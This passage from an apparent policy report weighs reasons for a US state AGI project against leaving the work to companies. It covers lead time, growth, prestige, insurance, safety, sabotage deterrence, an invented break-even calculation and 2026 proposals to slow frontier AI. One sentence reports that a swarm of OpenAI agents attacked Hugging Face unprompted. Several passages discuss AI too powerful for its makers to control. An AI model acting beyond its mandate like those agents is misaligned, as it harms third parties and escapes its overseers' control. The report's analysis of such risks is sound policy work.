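A lead in AI would also take time to use. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists converting such a lead into a decisive advantage among the difficult challenges for a US national project. A superintelligence might design a better missile quickly, but people would still have to build a factory to produce it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A lead that short could end before the first missile was finished. Aschenbrenner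 expects AI that does AI research to lengthen the lead, but a rival close behind would soon have similar AI.

### Growth that companies already want

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly accelerate economic growth. If he is even partly right, the gains would far exceed the cost of any project in this report. But this is a reason for someone to build advanced AI, not necessarily a government, since companies are already trying.

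Economists usually defend public research spending by arguing that private investors would spend too little, because much of the benefit goes to other people. Private investors may spend too little on some AI work, such as safety research or the unfashionable approaches that Chessen and Martell want to fund. This is harder to believe of general models, because companies already spend so heavily on them.

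A government can also share in the gains without building anything. It will tax the profits and wages, and it could own part of the companies. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, Sen. Bernie Sanders compares his proposal to the public funds of Norway and Alaska. His office says that if the companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. But if a state laboratory failed, taxpayers would bear the whole loss.

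Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, has a deeper objection to the growth argument. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain economic power from a general technology mainly by spreading it through many industries, rather than by inventing it or dominating one new industry. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools more widely through its factories, partly because it had more engineers who could use them. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American businesses put computers to wider use. If AI follows this pattern, a government that wants growth should help ordinary firms use existing models, as China's AI Plus programme does, rather than set up an AGI laboratory.

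Townhall's column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) cites an estimate that leading developers use less than 40 percent of their computing power to run their systems for users. That figure would worry anyone who agrees with Ding, but the column gives the estimate without attribution, and some of the rest must go to training the products that people will use next year.

AGI might also be an exception to Ding's pattern. The technologies he studied spread slowly because people had to learn to install and run them, and AGI could do much of that work itself. But a hospital would still have to change its records, rules and insurance before AGI could treat patients. So the country that reached AGI first might get some of the growth sooner, but its rivals could catch up if they made changes like these faster.

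### Prestige without a finish line

The best argument for seeking prestige is still Lyndon Johnson's from 1961, that other countries side with the country they expect to lead. The White House's slogan about winning the race for "Super Intelligence" appeals to much the same feeling.

Unlike Apollo, though, AGI has no obvious moment of victory. If the United States announced that it had built AGI, China could reply that the machine didn't qualify, and specialists would disagree. More specific achievements are easier to judge. Common Dreams reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, believes he and Claude have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Nobody has verified the proof yet, but other mathematicians can check it line by line. A government that wanted prestige would do better to promise such a result.

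Companies are also already earning the prestige from advances in AI. A state project that reached AGI a year after Google would embarrass its government, whereas no company in 1961 could have beaten NASA to the Moon.

Voters may also not be proud of AGI. Townhall mentions one poll in which a majority, including Trump voters, favoured an immediate halt to superintelligence development, and another in which 63 percent thought the technology could destroy humanity. Many Americans thought Apollo cost too much, but few saw it as a threat to their lives.

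### Insurance against a surprise

A government may want insurance against being wrong about AGI even if it doesn't believe that AGI is close or that a rival is racing to build it. Michael Kuiken of the 2024 commission made a similar argument. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman come close to it in *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, late November 2026), where they write that countries have a "growing stake" in developing the most capable systems. Of the five reasons, this is probably the most persuasive to an official, because nobody wants to be the person who failed to prepare.

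An AGI project would be useful insurance only if it made a rival's surprise less likely or less harmful. If the rival's spies could steal the finished model, the project might cause the surprise it was supposed to prevent. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models. Providing that help would cost far less than a crash programme, and it would protect a lead the country already has.

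Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes that an AGI project should have a geopolitics division to track rivals' progress and prepare plans for events such as a stolen model or a rival's AGI. A government could set up that division without the project, and could draft the legal orders for pooling companies' chips in case they were needed. If these precautions cost a few hundred million dollars a year, a finance ministry would need a strong reason to spend several hundred times as much on the project.

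Funding an AGI project as insurance might even increase the danger. Sarah Kreps argues that the riskiest time is a long period before AGI in which states can't tell how close their rivals are. She would prefer a fast, open race, because everyone would know where they stood. A secret project would add to the uncertainty she describes. Her co-author Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous because competitors skip safety work to stay ahead, which he says is already happening among companies. If he is right, an open project would be dangerous too, because rivals would see it and hurry.

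### One public laboratory, or one for the world

The safety argument differs because it gives the state a reason to build AGI itself. Competing companies may release models before they understand them, for fear that a rival will release one first. A single national project would have no domestic competitor, and fewer people would have access to its models.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, but she describes how a cautious project could work. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal power to stop the training of a new model. Engineers as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Before each new stage, the project would have to show why it was safe to continue, and a separate team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

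The motive she expects the government to have would make the project's safety rules harder to follow. She thinks the ultimate goal would probably be to reach AGI before America's adversaries, but she wants the leaders to keep the option of giving that goal up. A president who had used warnings about China to get $100 billion a year from Congress would find it very hard to announce a pause when the engineers became uneasy.

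Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rated a national project against other possible futures. They favour an eventual worldwide halt to the most advanced AI work.

| Scenario | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies build AI with light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
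| Rivals hold each other back by threatening sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| Worldwide ability to halt, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

These are judgements, and the scenario the paper favours comes out best. The paper still credits the national project with limiting misuse, as one would expect with fewer people having access, but not with lowering the risk of losing control, because the project would still be racing against other countries.

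Central control also means trusting the people in charge. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would regulate it. He was objecting to a regulator with a kill switch, but his complaint applies much more strongly to a government that owned the only AGI. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein doesn't expect superintelligence at all and thinks the real danger is the people who control today's systems.

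An international project would deal with the race more directly. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban the work elsewhere and share the benefits, so none would need to hurry for fear of another getting there first. They set aside whether governments would agree to the ban, though everything else in their plan depends on it. Governments that could enforce the ban could also stop the work altogether, and it isn't obvious that they would still want the consortium.

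Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect less cooperation than that. They suggest an "AI cartel" in which leading states and companies enforce common standards, such as separate hardware or watermarks that identify military systems. Each member would keep building its own AI, so the cartel would not affect the choice between a state project and private companies.

### Paying for a capability before naming its uses

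All five reasons are about benefits, so the practical question is whether a state will fund a general capability before it can say what it is for. States sometimes do. A country keeps an army without knowing which war it will fight, and Licklider's office at ARPA funded research whose best results nobody had listed in advance. If a ministry had asked the first computer engineers for a full list of uses, the list would have been short and mostly wrong.

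The ministry may not be able to tell when it has wasted its money. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that promises about AGI concern a future so distant and undefined that nobody can check them now. He contrasts broad technologies with narrow ones such as insulin. If a new insulin doesn't work, its makers have little to fall back on, whereas the promoters of a technology with vague uses can describe it differently after a disappointment and carry on. DARPA did something like this when it stopped asking for machine intelligence and started asking for fast computers.

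Belsunces Gonçalves is mostly writing about private investors, who, unlike taxpayers, may sell their shares before anyone learns whether the promise was true. But he shows that promises of AGI are hard to test, which would be equally true if AGI were only a few years away. A state could limit its losses by paying in stages, with each payment depending on tasks that independent examiners choose after the engineers have finished training the system. The project would still aim for general intelligence, and the ministry could stop at each stage.

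A government could instead name a use first. The Townhall column calls for President Trump to direct the Genesis Mission at curing cancer before his term ends, and for developers to promise at least 75 percent of their computing power to outside users. Voters would understand a cure for cancer much more easily than general capability. But cancer is many diseases, clinical trials often take years, and the term ends in January 2029, so the deadline looks hopeless. The plan would also change what the government buys. An office that had to cure cancer would want models of cells and proteins, and would have little reason to pay for a system that could also do unrelated work, such as running a port.

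An official who wanted AGI for its own sake might still get the first billion dollars by promising a cure for cancer. That promise would be a weak justification for the next hundred billion, since a cheaper specialised model might find the same drugs.

### When the reasons for racing count against it

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the military case for racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and then examine what else would follow.

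A rival that believed AGI would give its owner a decisive military advantage would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack before the project finished. A system powerful enough to defeat any army might also be too powerful for its makers to control, especially if they built it in a hurry. If they did control it, a handful of officials would hold power that no legislature or court could check. All three dangers grow with the size of the advantage. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state should prefer a world in which nobody races, so long as it can trust the others to hold back.

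Their argument applies only to a government that expects a great deal from AGI. A ministry that hopes only for faster growth and better logistics has no reason to fear that pursuing it will provoke a war, but it also lacks the best reason for a crash programme. The hardest part of their proposal is trust, because on their assumption a state that cheated successfully would win everything.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take the idea of an attack further in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the work. The rivals could begin with spying and cyberattacks on model training, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. They therefore advise against a Manhattan Project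 for AGI, which would need an enormous and very visible site.

Barnett and Scher worry that this kind of deterrence works only while states can see one another's projects and reach them. States can plausibly do both today, when training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, but a more efficient method could let a project fit into a building that nobody was watching. Karl Mueller adds that a victim might not know who had carried out a cyberattack or killed a scientist. Threatening to retaliate does little to deter an attacker who expects to stay anonymous.

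American companies have been openly trying to build AGI for years, and there is no public evidence that a rival has destroyed a data centre to stop them. Rivals may not believe AGI is near, or they may think an attack would do them more harm than good. A declared state project might change their minds, because it would concentrate the work in fewer places and show that the government meant to win. The same research spread across several companies would look more like ordinary business. So a government worried about sabotage would have a reason to leave AGI to companies, even if it could build AGI faster itself.

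### An illustrative calculation

This example uses invented figures to show what such a project depends on. Suppose the project costs $100 billion a year for five years, or $500 billion in all, and AGI adds $300 billion a year, roughly 1 percent of American GDP today, to the economy forever. At a discount rate of 5 percent, which accounts for future money being worth less than money now, that income is worth $300 billion ÷ 0.05, or $6 trillion.

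If AGI might otherwise never arrive, the project breaks even when it raises the chance of AGI by about 8 percentage points ($500 billion ÷ $6 trillion). This calculation doesn't discount the costs. If the ministry discounts both costs and benefits, pays at the end of each year and gets the first benefits in the sixth year, the costs come to $433 billion in today's terms and AGI is worth $4.7 trillion. The project then has to raise the chance of AGI by about 9 points to break even.

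The project might not add even eight or nine points, because companies might well reach AGI without it. If they were certain to, and the project only brought AGI forward by a year, the country would gain one extra year of benefits, worth about $300 billion, and lose $200 billion overall. The project would have to bring AGI forward by about 20 months to cover its cost.

Amodei would probably think a benefit of $300 billion a year is absurdly low. At $3 trillion a year, bringing AGI forward by a year would repay the project six times over. But a benefit that large would also give companies more reason to hurry, which would make it harder for a government to bring AGI forward by a whole year.

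If a rival might get AGI first, the calculation should also include the loss the project could prevent. Let *L* be the loss to the country if the rival gets AGI first, and let *q* be the amount by which the project reduces the chance of that. The project that saves only a year then breaks even when *q* × *L* reaches $200 billion.

| Loss if the rival is first | Reduction in that chance needed to break even |
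|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 20 percentage points |
| $2 trillion | 10 points |
| $6 trillion | 3.3 points |
| $20 trillion | 1 point |

Someone who expects a rival's AGI to be catastrophic can justify a national AGI project even if it would only slightly reduce the odds of that catastrophe. This explains why supporters of such a project talk about China more than about growth. It also means that the case for the project depends almost entirely on how much harm a rival's AGI would do and how much the project would change the odds, and nobody knows either.

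Amodei's estimate of the American lead suggests that *q* could be small. If the rival is nine months behind, it would probably lose anyway, and the project would only widen the lead. If the rival is secretly three months ahead, saving a year would reverse the result. If the rival responds with a crash programme, *q* could fall to zero or below.

The project could also cause a disaster through war, sabotage or an AI that its makers can't control. If it raised the chance of a $20 trillion disaster by one percentage point, the expected cost would be $200 billion, which would cancel the whole gain in the last row of the table. This calculation illustrates Katzke and Futerman's argument that anyone who assumes very high stakes when counting the benefits must also assume them when counting the risks.

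### What the calls for limits would mean for a state project

By late 2026 some of the people building advanced AI were asking for it to arrive later. In a September essay, Amodei gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He thought an extra year or two before AI became critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time well.

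In the example above, a year's delay costs $300 billion, which would be worth paying if it cut the chance of a $20 trillion disaster by 1.5 percentage points. Amodei clearly believes that an extra year of caution is worth more than getting AGI a year sooner, though he didn't make this calculation. A crash programme would spend public money on the opposite belief.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". So he still accepts the main premise of a race, but he wants a law that would apply only to leading AI companies. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block them from training, using or releasing a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The law would also make a company wait 60 to 90 days before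 using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for now. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, in The Straits Times, reports that it has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down a little when he ought to stop. He supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to become extremely capable, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

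Altman and Brockman would go further than Amodei by limiting how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. They write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control of the future. They think AI should increase people's power over their own lives, which rules out building it as an end in itself.

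They propose to set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. OpenAI calls perplexity the closest approximation to a model's IQ. Anyone who enforces such limits needs a measurable threshold, as a finance officer does, and a government could in principle write a perplexity target into the budget for an AGI project. But nobody knows which score would mean that a model could do nearly any job.

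Both proposals leave companies to build AGI. Amodei wants the government to regulate them, while Altman and Brockman call on developers to work together on common standards. The companies have an obvious interest in keeping the work, since a state laboratory would be their most serious competitor. Le Pogam argues that Amodei's plan, which covers only firms with large legal teams, would let the established developers write the rules and shut out competitors.

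A law that restricted only companies could push the government towards building AGI itself. Suppose an agency barred every company from training models above some threshold, and the intelligence services then reported that China had trained a model above it. The government's own laboratories might be the only ones in the country allowed to respond. The agency would already employ people who understood the most advanced models, and officials could start an AGI project as an emergency exception, without the long debate in Congress that a new programme would normally require.

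A bill from Sanders and Casar would rule out that possibility more firmly. It would bar any "person or entity" from developing or deploying superintelligence, which it defines in a way that would probably cover AGI too. The phrase "person or entity" seems broad enough to include a Pentagon contractor. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

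In September, the Associated Press said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. After the Democrats won in November, Sanders called on the new majority to pass a ban, and Representative Yassamin Ansari said that Congress couldn't wait until 2027. Neither speaks for the whole party, but Congress is unlikely to give the government $100 billion a year to build such a machine while it is seriously debating whether to make building one a crime.

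People usually cite China both to oppose a ban and to argue for a government project. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, told Common Dreams that China also worries about the risk of extinction and that it was too early to give up on international policy. The bill would direct the United States to seek agreements against building superintelligence anywhere, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. If those talks failed and Congress had banned the work at home, the case for a government project as insurance against being surprised by a rival would be stronger than it is now, because American companies would no longer be providing that insurance.
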